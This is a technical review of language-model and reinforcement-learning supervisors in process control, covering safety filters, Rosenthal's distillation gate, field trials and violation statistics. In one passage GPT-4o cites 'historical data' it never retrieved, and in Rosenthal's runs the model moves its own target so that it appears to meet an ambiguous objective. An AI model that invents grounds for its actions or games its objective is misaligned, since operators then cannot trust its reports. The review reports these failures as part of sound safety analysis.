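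Yin, Lu and colleagues use reinforcement learning to learn the filter's constraints, which a conventional predictive filter calculates from a model of the plant. The learned filter still solves an optimisation with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, but training sets the numbers in the constraints. The reward penalises violations and large corrections, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves a request almost unchanged. Another bonus for each step survived discourages the filter from ending a run early to avoid later penalties.

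Because the filter keeps this form, engineers can check it after training by searching for a state in the safe set and a request that together would take the plant out of the set despite the filter. If the plant stays inside even in the worst case, every later state is inside too. Yin, Lu and colleagues report that in numerical tests their filter was safer, intervened less and ran faster than both a conventional predictive filter and an ordinary neural network.

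The certificate applies to fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. Training needs no plant model, but the worst-case search uses the plant's equations and assumes they are linear. It also assumes the filter solves its optimisation fully, whereas the fast version stops after about ten iterations. The search is nonconvex, so a solver may find only a local worst case and miss a more dangerous one.

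### What a filter costs and what it can hide

Every margin for noise, disturbances or model error keeps the plant further from its limits, and plants often run most cheaply near those limits. Prediction itself can have little effect on performance. It lowered the tank's target by only 0.3°C for half a swing, whereas a 0.5°C allowance for stray heat would still apply after the tank had settled. Better sensors and models may therefore recover more of the lost performance than a more elaborate filter.

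A filter can also hide a supervisor's faults. With Bo and colleagues' run-time check on, the plant never left its safe set, even under a policy that sometimes failed without it. An owner who looked only at the plant's record would have no reason to distrust the policy until someone bypassed the check or the check's model went wrong.

A supervisor that always requests too much also leaves the filter to set the operating point. Suppose it requests 60°C for the tank at every update. The governor raises the target whenever there is room, so the tank reaches its 29°C limit and stays there. The record shows no violations, but any disturbance or model error the governor hasn't allowed for can now cause one.

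Engineers can detect this by logging each request beside the target that replaced it and tracking how often κ is below 1. They also need to record which constraint caused each intervention. Most of the blocks in Rosenthal's distillation tests came from a purity limit set exactly at the target, so counting interventions alone would have made a badly chosen limit look like a fault in the supervisor.

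## How do language models perform as supervisors?

Nobody can bound a language model's policy slope, so evidence about its safety comes mainly from testing the whole system. Rosenthal's distillation study is one of the most detailed tests, but it is a single-author preprint (July 2026) that covers one simulated column.

### The distillation experiment

The column should deliver a light product that is 99% light component and a heavy product that is only 1% light component. Rosenthal compared four ways of running it:

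| Configuration | Source of the purity targets | Controller that carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| PID only | Fixed at the specification | PID |
| Predictive control | Fixed at the specification | Linear predictive controller |
| Language model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every five minutes | Linear predictive controller |
| Language model with gate | The same model, after a simulated check | Linear predictive controller |

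The main comparison tested the ungated language model against predictive control alone at 16 operating points away from the nominal one, covering every combination of four feed rates and four feed compositions. Each run lasted an hour of simulated time, or 12 decisions. Rosenthal repeated the language-model runs with ten random seeds because the model's answers vary.

The model did better than the predictive controller at target acquisition but much worse at disturbance rejection. In target acquisition, the column started away from its specification and had to reach it. The model's error was about 0.35 times the predictive controller's (upper confidence limit 0.36). In disturbance rejection, the column started on specification and the feed then changed. The model's error was about 10 times the predictive controller's (upper confidence limit 16). Both ratios compare the 95th percentile of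 the error, so they describe nearly the worst runs rather than typical ones.

Rosenthal's explanation is that the predictive controller plans with a linear approximation of the column, which can fit poorly away from the nominal point, and that the language model helps by choosing different targets there. The study did not test a nonlinear predictive controller, which might have removed this advantage. Both errors were also large in absolute terms. The language model's error was 58.55 mole-fraction-minutes (the deviation in purity added up over time), which averages about 20 percentage points even when spread over all five one-hour scenarios. About 416 of the 800 acquisition runs with this model failed, so the favourable ratio may also describe only the runs that did not fail.

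Rosenthal also tried the language model as a supervisor for the plain PID controllers at the nominal operating point. The table gives the errors in mole-fraction-minutes, and those for the language model are medians.

| Change in feed | PID, fixed targets | Predictive control, fixed targets | Language model over predictive control | Language model over PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more flow | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
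| 20% less flow | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| 10% more light component | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| 10% less light component | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

When supervising PID control, the language model made the error two to eight times as large as it was with fixed targets. When supervising predictive control, it did better than fixed targets only when the feed contained more of the light component. In that scenario the model kept setting the targets to the specification, the same values as the fixed targets, so its choices can't explain the improvement. A difference in the controller's settings or timing may explain it, and the same may be true of other small differences in the table.

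### The gate

The gate is the 30-minute simulated check described earlier. Each simulation starts from a copy of the plant's current state, with the conventional controllers running as normal and the feed held at its current value. The gate checks nine constraints covering the two purities, the liquid held in the condenser and reboiler, the physically possible flows and compositions, and the actuators' range. When it blocks a proposal, it keeps the last target it accepted and records which constraint failed and by how much.

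The gate resembles a reference governor that can choose only κ = 0 or κ = 1. It also had an unusual advantage, because its simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant. Rosenthal reports that the gate caught every violation among 1,839 proposals, where a violation was defined by the gate's own forecasts. Rosenthal acknowledges that this result confirms only that the logs are consistent.

Rosenthal tested the gate at four operating points, including the nominal one, with five scenarios and ten seeds each. One scenario had no disturbance.

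### Drift through permitted targets

The most serious failure occurred at a high feed rate, after the flow rose another 20%. In 6 of 10 ungated runs, the model treated the disturbed column's readings as its new specification. The product drifted, the model moved the target to match, and the next reading was worse. In one run, the light component in the heavy product reached 69% when it should have stayed at 1%. At a second operating point, 5 of 10 runs failed in a similar way, but the light product's purity fell instead.

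When a policy copies the reading into the target, the target moves by the same amount and in the same direction as the deviation, so the policy has a slope of one. In the earlier example of a fixed policy, this is the borderline case in which a deviation never fades, so the effects of successive feed disturbances accumulate.

A simplified calculation shows why the gate doesn't catch this early. Suppose the heavy product may contain at most 3% of the light component, and the reading always peaks 0.3 percentage points above the current target. The model starts with the 1% specification as its target, then uses each peak as its next target.

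| Proposed target | Peak in the gate's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | 1.6% | Accepted |
| 1.6% | 1.9% | Accepted |
| 1.9% | 2.2% | Accepted |
| 2.2% | 2.5% | Accepted |
| 2.5% | 2.8% | Accepted |
| 2.8% | 3.1% | Blocked |

The gate then holds the target at 2.5%, the last value it accepted. Every forecast was correct assuming a constant target, but none included the model's next proposal. The gate keeps the product within the safety limit but does not bring it back to 1%.

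In Rosenthal's tests, the gate cut the median error from 6.40 to 0.49 at the first operating point and from 2.41 to 0.51 at the second. None of the runs examined, with or without the gate, returned to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification before the hour ended. In the first evaluation, seven of the 48 proposals the gate blocked at these two points were the model's attempts to return to the specification. At least one was blocked because the forecast contained a physically impossible negative flow. None of the 47 proposals blocked in a second set of runs was such an attempt, so the problem may be uncommon.

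Rosenthal added one line to the prompt, and it worked better than the gate. The original instructions were to minimise the integrated error, but they did not specify that the error was measured from the operator's specification, so a model that moves its target to the current reading can appear to satisfy them. The added line removed this ambiguity. Drift fell from 6 of 10 runs to none at the first point and from 5 of 10 to none at the second, and median errors fell to 0.13 and 0.10 without the gate. Ten runs without drift would, on their own, be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, but all ten runs at each point were also numerically identical, which suggests that the clearer wording removed the variation that had caused the failures. Rosenthal tested this change only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

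The ambiguous wording is specific to language models, but the drift can occur with other supervisors. A reinforcement-learning policy that could move its own target would also learn to do so if its reward measured the error from that target. Any check that examines one proposal at a time can miss a harmful sequence, whatever software produces the proposals.

A limit on the distance between the target and the specification would catch such a drift earlier. With a limit of half a point, the second proposal in the example would fail. The limit would also restrict the model's freedom to choose unusual targets, which may be what helped it in target acquisition. An engineer could apply the limit only after the plant has reached its specification, though Rosenthal didn't test this.

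### A specification placed on a limit

Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 happened because the light product's target was also its upper safety limit, so the gate blocked even the correct target.

Rosenthal expected this only for disturbances that raise the light product's purity. It also happened when the feed contained less of the light component, because the column still settled slightly above the limit. A single comparison run with PID controllers showed the same pattern of corrections, so the offset probably doesn't depend on the predictive controller. The gate would have imposed the same blocks on a person setting the targets by hand.

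The 590 interventions had three different effects:

- In 318, the gate replaced a target that departed from the specification with the specification itself.
- In 221, the model had already proposed the specification. The gate rejected it and then applied it anyway, as the last accepted target.
- In 51, no accepted target existed yet, so the run ended.

In the 221 cases, the old target was no longer a proven fallback. The gate had accepted the specification at the first decision, before the feed changed, and it didn't check the target again before falling back on it.

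Many of the 318 corrections were useful. When the feed flow fell by 20% at the nominal point, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. But most of these corrections occurred because almost any target near 99% failed the check and the fallback happened to be the specification. The back-off that Rosenthal recommends would stop the unnecessary blocks, but probably also most of the accidental corrections, so an owner who adopted it would have to test the model's proposals again.

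Fifty of the 51 ended runs were the ones already described, at an operating point with a low feed rate. Without the gate, the model hadn't drifted there in any of ten runs after the 20% flow increase. The gate therefore made the column inoperable at a point where the supervisor had behaved well. The remaining run ended without any disturbance. The model's first request was for 98% and 2% instead of 99% and 1%, the forecast violated the heavy product's limit, and the gate had no fallback.

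### A second model

Rosenthal repeated the 16-point comparison with Nemotron-3-Super, an openly available model from NVIDIA. In disturbance rejection, its error was 1.7 to 2 times the predictive controller's. DeepSeek's error was also higher than the controller's, but by a much larger margin. In target acquisition, only 33 of Nemotron's 800 runs finished. Those 33 gave a favourable ratio of about 0.34, but that figure excludes the 767 runs that failed.

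The two models also ran with different settings, so Rosenthal can't attribute the difference in results to the models alone. Nemotron used a lower sampling temperature, which makes word choice less random, and at first it answered without a reasoning step. The replication supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that both models were worse than linear predictive control at holding this column steady.

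### Language models with other kinds of check

Most related designs also put the safety mechanism outside the model. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) places the formal guarantee in a certified component such as a safety filter. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that proposes recovery actions after a fault and an external validator that accepts or rejects them. When the validator rejects an action, it returns the reason to the model. After a set number of failed attempts, an engineered fallback takes over.

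The validator can use fixed rules or a simulation. Rules are quick and can reject a request for a pump that doesn't exist, but they can't detect that a temperature target is out of reach because the cooling valve is fully open. A simulation can detect this, but it takes longer and requires a model of the plant. The tutorial reports no performance figures.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested language models as supervisors of a simulated reactor and distillation column with eight PI loops. They created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each. The models could change set-points, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows in how many scenarios the plant stopped with each model and type of check.

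| Model | No further check | Second language-model call | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

For the three stronger models, the checks made little difference. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in nine scenarios without a check, eleven when the check was a second language-model call, and five when it was either simulation or rules. The second call went to the same model, so it may have repeated the first call's mistakes. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance.

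Llama may have improved so much because a required form prompted it to act, rather than because the rules blocked bad actions. When a single pump failed, the unchecked Llama did nothing. Under the rules, it had to submit a form naming its evidence and the procedure it was following, and it then started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The study also didn't test a simple program that starts a standby pump whenever the main one fails, so it can't show how much of the improvement over no intervention required a language model.

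Some interventions made matters worse. When a drum that collects condensed liquid began to leak, an unchecked GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's level target. The level controller then withdrew more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes instead of 46. In the four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, none of the single actions tested kept the plant within its limits. No validator could have found a good action among them, and the right response was to call for help.

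The simulation used to check actions was again an exact copy of the plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the model and validator worked. The pause matters because a failed reflux pump stopped the unassisted plant just under seven minutes after the fault. With Mistral and the simulation check, one decision took an average of six minutes and 45 seconds on the researchers' hardware, and the fault had to be detected first.

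### One agent for each loop

In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) give each control loop its own language-model agent and settle conflicts with fixed priorities. If one agent in a barn requests 40% ventilation to control temperature and another requests 70% to remove moisture, a maximum selector, a standard component in process control, applies 70%. In the version with a fixed-rule coordinator, no language model can change this logic.

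Nogueira and Skogestad tested the design on a four-day case of dairy-barn ventilation, with a small model running offline on a consumer graphics card. Each agent gave a written reason for its decisions every five minutes. The selector guarantees which request is applied, but the requests can still be wrong. If the moisture agent mistakenly requested 30%, the selector would apply the temperature agent's 40% and the barn would stay too damp. Rosenthal's gate could catch that error with its forecast, but the forecast requires a plant model.

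### Direct control and specialised training

Language models have had mixed results when driving actuators or tuning controllers. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* cites a water-tank study in which a language model failed to regulate the tank directly. When the model adjusted the gains of a PID controller instead, the response improved in normal conditions, but the adjustments became irregular when a sensor drifted.

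In *Large Language Models for Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), GPT-4o directly controlled the heater and fan in a physical greenhouse about half a metre wide, and followed the temperature reference reasonably well without any other tools. Adding a predictive model made the heater settings more varied but didn't reliably reduce the error. A small greenhouse warms and cools slowly and has little that can go wrong, so this success doesn't contradict the water-tank failure.

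Training a model for the task can help more than using a larger general model. In the PID-tuning framework's own simulations, two large hosted models reached acceptable gains in 75 to 89% of cases after feedback. A much smaller model, trained on the task with simulated stability tests, succeeded on its first attempt in 94% of cases.

Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *LC-Opt*, using a simulated cooling system based on the Frontier supercomputer. They first trained reinforcement-learning policies. The best policy kept server temperatures between 20 and 40°C for 96% of the time, compared with 77% for standard rules. They then trained language models to copy a policy's decisions. The best of these models used less cooling-tower power and gave lower average temperatures than the policy it copied, and it outperformed language models that were given a few examples instead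 of this training. However, a lower average doesn't show how often the temperature exceeded 40°C, and these systems set flows and valve positions as well as targets.

### Explanations, settings and updates

Language models are attractive as supervisors partly because they give written reasons, which can help with diagnosis. In Rosenthal's runs, the model's rationale described how it was following the falling purity. But a fluent reason can be false. When a database query failed in the greenhouse tests, GPT-4o set the heater to 75%, turned on the fan and cited "historical data" that it had never retrieved. Rasheed and colleagues could spot the error because the log showed no retrieved data. The rules in Vyas and Mercangöz's study address such failures by requiring every cited item to exist in a trusted record.

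Human reviewers can miss such errors too. In one example from Naug and colleagues, a language model explained that a policy was moving cooling away from a relatively cool branch, but the policy had sent that branch 61% of the coolant. The human expert called the explanation "one of the better examples".

Small changes in how a model runs can also alter its behaviour. With Nemotron on an undisturbed column, Rosenthal found almost no error at sampling temperatures up to 0.6, a sharp loss of performance at 0.8 and instability at 1.0, unless the model reasoned before answering. With DeepSeek, the software's setting to turn reasoning off had no effect because the hosting company's template left it on. In every trial, two other models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GLM-5.2, failed to follow the required output protocol.

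An owner may also have little control over when the model changes. Vyas and colleagues recommend fixing the model version, recording it with each decision, and replaying recorded fault scenarios before every update. They also warn that manipulated plant text could carry hidden instructions to the model. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) suggests that such systems should start as advisers in non-critical roles before gaining closed-loop authority.

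Replay tests need to cover several decisions in a row. Rosenthal first chose a 49-billion-parameter model that showed no problems in single-decision tests. Over a full hour on an undisturbed column, it accumulated an error of 1.234 mole-fraction-minutes, while the two larger models that replaced it each had an error of 0.000.

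## What have deployments in working plants shown?

Most of the language-model supervisors described above ran on simulated plants, as have most other learned controllers. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of data-centre control. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five reached physical hardware or a production facility. These counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts.

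The few field trials were mostly designed to measure energy savings, and they are much better evidence about savings than about safety. A trial of a few months can detect a 10% saving because the plant uses energy every hour, but it provides very little evidence about an accident that would happen once in ten years.

### Energy savings

A cooling plant uses more energy on hot days, so a fair trial has to compare the new and old controllers in similar weather. Luo and colleagues alternated between them daily for three months at each of their two sites. They discarded data from the two hours after every handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it.

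Differences in weather between the hours being compared can affect the measured result as much as a real saving does. Suppose a plant uses 500 kW in hot hours and 300 kW in mild ones, whichever controller is running. If 40% of the software's hours are hot, compared with 60% of the old rules' hours, the plant averages 380 kW under the software and 420 kW under the old rules, so the software appears to save 9.5% even though it saves nothing.

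With this design, the software saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had retuned the old rules before the trials, so Luo and colleagues expect a larger gain over an average plant. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, one of them from 19 July to 1 November 2021 with a pause in August. The software saved most in cool weather with a light load and less in hot weather with a heavy load, possibly because the equipment was then near capacity and left the software few choices. Actuators are also most likely to saturate in hot weather with a heavy load, so a midsummer trial might have given less favourable results.

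The savings grew as the trial went on. This may be because the software learned from more data, but the engineers also fixed bugs along the way, and the autumn weather left more room for savings. Luo and colleagues couldn't separate these causes.

The reported saving at Google's data centres was larger, but the comparison behind it was weaker. Gamble and Gao report that efficiency was 12% better when the software first took direct control and about 30% better nine months later. The baseline was the data centres' own past performance, so other changes over that period, such as equipment upgrades, could have contributed. Google had earlier reported a 40% cut in cooling energy from a system that only advised operators. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later faulted that figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

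*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed data-centre trial. The researchers trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of a Chinese data centre's own records, without a simulator, and let it run the air-cooling units in two server rooms during 2024. They report savings of 14 to 21%.

The highest figure, a 21% reduction, comes from a weak comparison. Zhan and colleagues divided the power used by the cooling units by the power used by the servers. In the first room, this ratio was 4.32% under the old PID controllers and 3.40% under the policy. But the PID measurement covers seven and a half hours in May, and the policy measurement covers 24 hours in November. Comparisons within a single week in May gave reductions of 14 to 18%. In a longer test, the policy ran four units for two weeks and the PID controllers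 ran them for the next two. The ratio was lower under the policy at every level of server load.

The ratio also leaves out the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which could move some of the work to those machines. Zhan and colleagues checked for this in two before-and-after tests and found no noticeable change in water pump speed or incoming water temperature, but neither reading measures chiller power directly.

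These differences in method make it hard to compare savings between studies. Ullah and colleagues cite a review in which savings from machine-learning methods ranged from 2 to 89%.

### What the software controlled

Some of these systems are not set-point supervisors, so their safety records apply only partly to the designs discussed so far. In the production data centre, Zhan and colleagues' policy chose a fan speed and a valve opening for up to 11 cooling units every five minutes, replacing the inner loops instead of setting targets for them.

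The same researchers also built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where the policy did act as a supervisor. Every two minutes it chose a target temperature for the air entering the unit, and the unit's own controller adjusted the fan and compressor.

Even in the commercial cooling trials, the learned model didn't choose all twelve settings. A chiller could start or stop only once every two hours, so turning one off required knowing whether the others could carry the load for that long. The model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues wrote rules to choose the number of chillers and left most of the other settings to the model.

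*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned policy that sets speed limits on a 17-mile stretch of the I-24 motorway near Nashville. Every 30 seconds, the policy chooses a limit between 30 and 70 mph for each of 67 overhead signs. Drivers take the place of the inner loop, and many of them ignore the limit. During training, the researchers assumed that only 5% would comply. Low compliance weakens the outer feedback loop, because a change in the posted limit has little effect on the traffic that the policy measures next. Stable operation on this road is therefore weak evidence that a learned supervisor would be stable when setting targets for a chiller that follows them closely.

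Zhang and colleagues also mention a November 2022 experiment on the same motorway, in which researchers put learned controllers on 100 vehicles to smooth stop-and-go traffic. They call it the largest field test of its kind. It is relevant to set-point supervision only where the learned controller chose a speed and the car's standard cruise control carried it out.

### Violations in the field

The commercial cooling software broke some of its outcome constraints. In one of the two trials, it satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. This is evidence that the software was about as safe as the controller it replaced, at least by those measures. But an average rate doesn't show how far a reading went past its limit or how long it stayed there.

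Some of the violations occurred because a few limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to correct these limits during the project. The correction was reasonable, but it makes the violation counts harder to interpret, because relaxing a limit reduces the count even if the plant behaves exactly as before.

Zhan and colleagues report no violations in more than 2,000 hours. The main limit was 25°C for the aisles that deliver cold air to the servers. The PID controllers also stayed below this limit in the two-week comparison. The policy was therefore no worse on this measure, but the test can't show that it was safer.

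For part of those 2,000 hours, the policy controlled only some of the units. The data centre's operator first allowed it to run only four in each room, while PID controllers ran the rest and could respond if a room became warmer. The operator later allowed six units and finally all of them. The highest savings came from two runs with all units, which lasted 24 and 55 hours.

The policy had no hard safety constraint. Training subtracted a penalty from the reward when temperatures were too high, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough under unusual conditions. They also averaged the policy's last five outputs to prevent sudden jumps in the commands. This delays the response by about ten minutes on average, which could matter if the server load rises quickly.

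Results from the test room were less reassuring for learned supervisors in general. Zhan and colleagues lowered the temperature limit to 22°C and ran several control methods for six hours at each of three server loads. Their own policy stayed below the limit throughout. Two other learning methods, trained on the same records, performed poorly on temperature safety. One was conservative Q-learning, the cautious method described earlier. The researchers could not run this comparison in the production rooms, where a violation was unacceptable.

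### Interventions by people and other software

A low violation count may reflect good targets from the supervisor or interventions by the people and programs around it. An owner can't tell which without knowing how often those people and programs intervened.

In the commercial cooling trials, control went back to the old rules when the software found no permitted action or when a reading broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Either company could also end the software's control whenever its recommendations looked wrong, and a Trane operator then had to switch it back on by hand. Luo and colleagues mention such interventions, some of which exposed faulty sensor data, but don't say how many there were.

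People also corrected the software in less visible ways. The engineers regularly compared its decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had led to an action that the software's constraints prohibited, so the engineers relaxed the constraints. They also tested each newly trained model before using it. One test measured how much the predicted energy use changed when a chiller's target moved by half a degree, and compared the result with what engineers expected. The combined score from many such tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. An owner who bought only the learning algorithm, without these checks and corrections, would be running a different system from the one in the trials.

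The building management system could change an action before it reached the equipment, and Luo and colleagues don't report how often it did. Several times during the trials, engineers also revised the program that turned the software's output into equipment commands. Both kinds of change affect learning as well as safety. If the software requests 42°F and the building system applies 44°F, a model trained on the request will learn the effect of 44°F as if it were the effect of 42°F.

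Google's account of its data centres lists eight safeguards:

- The system monitors itself continuously for constraint violations.
- It moves to a neutral state automatically if one occurs.
- It makes that transfer gradually, to avoid a sudden change in the plant.
- Two separate layers check each action, one in the cloud and one on site.
- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
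- The software discards actions about which it is uncertain.
- The old rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the software at any time.

Google also restricted the software to a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, which gave up some savings. These safeguards are sensible, but the account of them comes from Google's own announcement. It describes the safety design and gives no figures for violations, automatic transfers or overrides, so readers can't tell from it how often the safeguards were needed.

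*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls this system a reinforcement-learning algorithm, but Gamble and Gao never use that term for it.

The motorway study is unusual in publishing its intervention rates. After the policy chooses a speed limit, fixed rules can change it. One keeps the posted limit near the actual traffic speed, another caps it at the legal maximum, and a third removes a brief rise between two lower limits. The table shows how often the signs displayed the policy's original choice between 8 March and 24 April 2024.

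| Direction and time | All 67 signs | 57 signs with the standard 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all hours | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.3% | 93.1% |
| Eastbound, all hours | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.3% | 86.6% |

The highest figure is the abstract's "up to 98%". It excludes the ten signs with a lower legal maximum. That is fair, because the policy did not receive the lower limits as input and the rule corrects it whenever traffic flows freely. But the figure includes the quiet hours, when choosing 70 mph is easy. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the rules changed more than one choice in eight. All the figures count a choice as the policy's own even if the software had first removed some options to prevent drops of more than 10 mph between signs.

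The rates measure how often the policy agreed with the rules, and Zhang and colleagues give no crash figures. The policy could agree with the rules 98% of the time and still leave crashes unchanged or make them worse.

### Running without control

A learned controller can also run in shadow mode, in which it computes commands from live readings but the plant doesn't carry them out. Zhang and colleagues tested their speed-limit software this way before connecting it to the signs.

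In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) describe a learned controller for 104 air-conditioning units in hotels. It chooses valve positions directly, so it isn't a set-point supervisor. They say they don't yet have measured results for comfort or energy under its control.

Ali and colleagues' development work shows why plant records can mislead a learner. They first built a simulator that looked up similar past situations in the hotel's logs. In those logs, valves were open when rooms were hot, because the old controllers had opened them to cool the rooms. On some units, the simulator reproduced this association instead of the valve's real effect. A policy that relied on the association would open a cold-water valve to warm a room, because it would have the wrong sign for the process gain. On most units, moving the valve in the simulator had no effect. The team first added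 physical corrections and later abandoned the simulator.

Shadow mode can catch absurd commands, missing data and software crashes without risk to the plant. But it can't reveal instability in the supervisor's own feedback loop, because the old controller is still in charge and the supervisor's targets don't affect the readings. A policy that changes its targets too sharply in response to small changes in the readings could run in shadow mode for months, appearing only to disagree with the old controller, and then start to oscillate on its first day in control.

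Ali and colleagues replayed 60 days of records and concluded that the controller was fit to take over, but that only an active pilot could show whether it was better than the old one. Their software can promote a unit from shadow mode after five hours if it predicts a violation rate below 40%, and it demotes a unit whose measured rate reaches 60%. A separate register must also list the unit as live before any command reaches it. Those thresholds might be acceptable for small departures from a comfortable temperature, but they would be far too loose for a limit that protects equipment.

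To measure savings after a handover, they plan to estimate how much energy the old controller would have used on the same days. They fit this estimate to data from days when the old controller ran. At one hotel, the estimated total for 46 days left out of the fit was within 0.07% of the metered total. Daily errors can cancel out in a total, so the estimate may be much less accurate over a short trial.

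### What a clean record can prove

The 2,000 hours of Zhan and colleagues are the longest violation-free record among these deployments. If every hour has the same independent chance p of a violation, the probability of n clean hours in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

p = 3/n

For 2,000 hours, the upper limit p on the share of hours with a violation is 0.15%, so the record is compatible with as many as 13 violating hours a year. For the test room, where the policy actually chose set-points, the main comparison lasted 18 hours, and the upper limit is about 15%.

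Some field tests are too short to put a useful upper limit on the rate of violations. The review of power systems describes DeepThermal, a learned controller for combustion in coal-fired and other thermal power stations, and reports that its experiments lasted 1 to 1.5 hours. Even if no violation occurred in 90 minutes, the true rate could be as high as one every half hour.

Hours of operation are not independent, because a server room that is cool at three o'clock will probably still be cool at four. If each day counts as only one test, the 2,000 hours amount to 83 tests, and the upper limit becomes 3.6% of days, or 13 days a year instead of 13 hours.

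The motorway record has the same problem on a larger scale. It covers 8.9 million decisions, but these came from 67 signs at two a minute each, so the data span only about 1,100 hours. Neighbouring signs also respond to the same traffic jam.

To show with the same confidence that a supervisor causes fewer than one violation every ten years, an owner would need 30 years of clean operation. Thirty similar plants could provide that in one year if they all ran the same software. But Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day, and Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months. Strictly, each new version starts a new record. Owners can carry over some confidence from the old version only if they have reason to think the new one behaves similarly.

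The calculation also assumes that the trial included dangerous conditions in their usual proportion. If a pump fails once every five years, a 2,000-hour trial will probably include no pump failure, and its record would not show how the policy responds to one. Engineers could test this by causing faults deliberately, but the operator of a working data centre has good reason to refuse.

Operators also decide where trials take place. At the data centre, they offered two rooms and gave the policy more authority only after good results. In the commercial buildings, engineers checked sensors, repaired data and retuned the old controls before the software took over. These precautions were responsible, but the results may not carry over to a plant with unreliable sensors and nobody monitoring it.

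The people who report these results usually built the systems. Employees of DeepMind, Google and Trane wrote the account of the commercial cooling trials. The data-centre study had funding and co-authors from Global Data Solutions, which supported the experiments, and the team that developed the motorway software wrote the study of it. These teams were often candid about problems, and Luo and colleagues devote more space to difficulties than to savings. But no outside group has published a replication of any of these trials.

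None of these accounts describes damaged equipment or an abandoned deployment. Such events may be rare, or companies may have little reason to publish them. Without a list of the trials that companies started, a plant owner can't tell how many ended early. Ullah and colleagues do cite one study in which performance declined in the field as conditions changed.

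## What protects the plant if the supervisor and its checks fail?

No field trial has run long enough to rule out a rare dangerous failure, so owners need defences that work without the supervisor. A fallback controller can take over setting targets, alarms can alert the operators, and an independent protection system can shut equipment down at a hard limit. Engineers want the fallback to act first because it keeps the plant running, but it can take over only if software or staff detect the failure in time.

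### Detecting a failure

A lost signal is the easiest failure to detect. The supervisor sends a counter with every target, and a timer in the plant's own control system reports a fault when the counter stops changing. If targets arrive every five minutes and the timer waits for two missed messages, it reports the fault ten minutes after the last good one. Until then, the inner loops hold the last target, which is usually harmless unless conditions change.

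Stale data are harder to detect. Suppose the air sensor in the cooling-coil example sticks at a reading 2°F too warm. The integrating supervisor, with a rate of 0.03 per minute, then lowers the water target by 3.6°F an hour, and its messages keep arriving on time. Timestamps on the readings reveal a broken connection, but not a faulty sensor that keeps sending the same value with a new timestamp. Engineers can detect such a fault by comparing two sensors or by checking that the reading still varies.

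The supervisor may also choose bad targets from good data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), a technical report on using AI in and around safety systems, describes monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data and others that compare outputs with a known boundary or a second model. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. Separate limits on each input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data, because the data may include hot days and nearly empty buildings but not the two together. A network's own confidence is also a poor guide, since classifiers often give wrong answers confidently.

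A monitor that is too sensitive can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If it checks every five minutes and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of checks, it produces about three false alarms a day. If the supervisor fails once a year, staff will see roughly a thousand false alarms for each real one.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. It combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module chooses which one controls the plant. The simple controller has a recovery region, the set of states from which it can bring the plant back without breaking a constraint. The module must switch to the simple controller while every state the plant could reach before the switch takes effect is still inside that region.

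For the drifting plant from the earlier example, dx/dt = x + u, the fallback can be the existing inner loop with its target fixed at zero. It recovers the plant from any x between −1 and 1. Suppose a faulty supervisor sends a target so high that the inner loop pushes upwards at full effort, u = 1. After a time h, x has risen to (x + 1)e^h − 1. This stays below 1 only if, at the moment of the check,

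x < 2e^(−h) − 1

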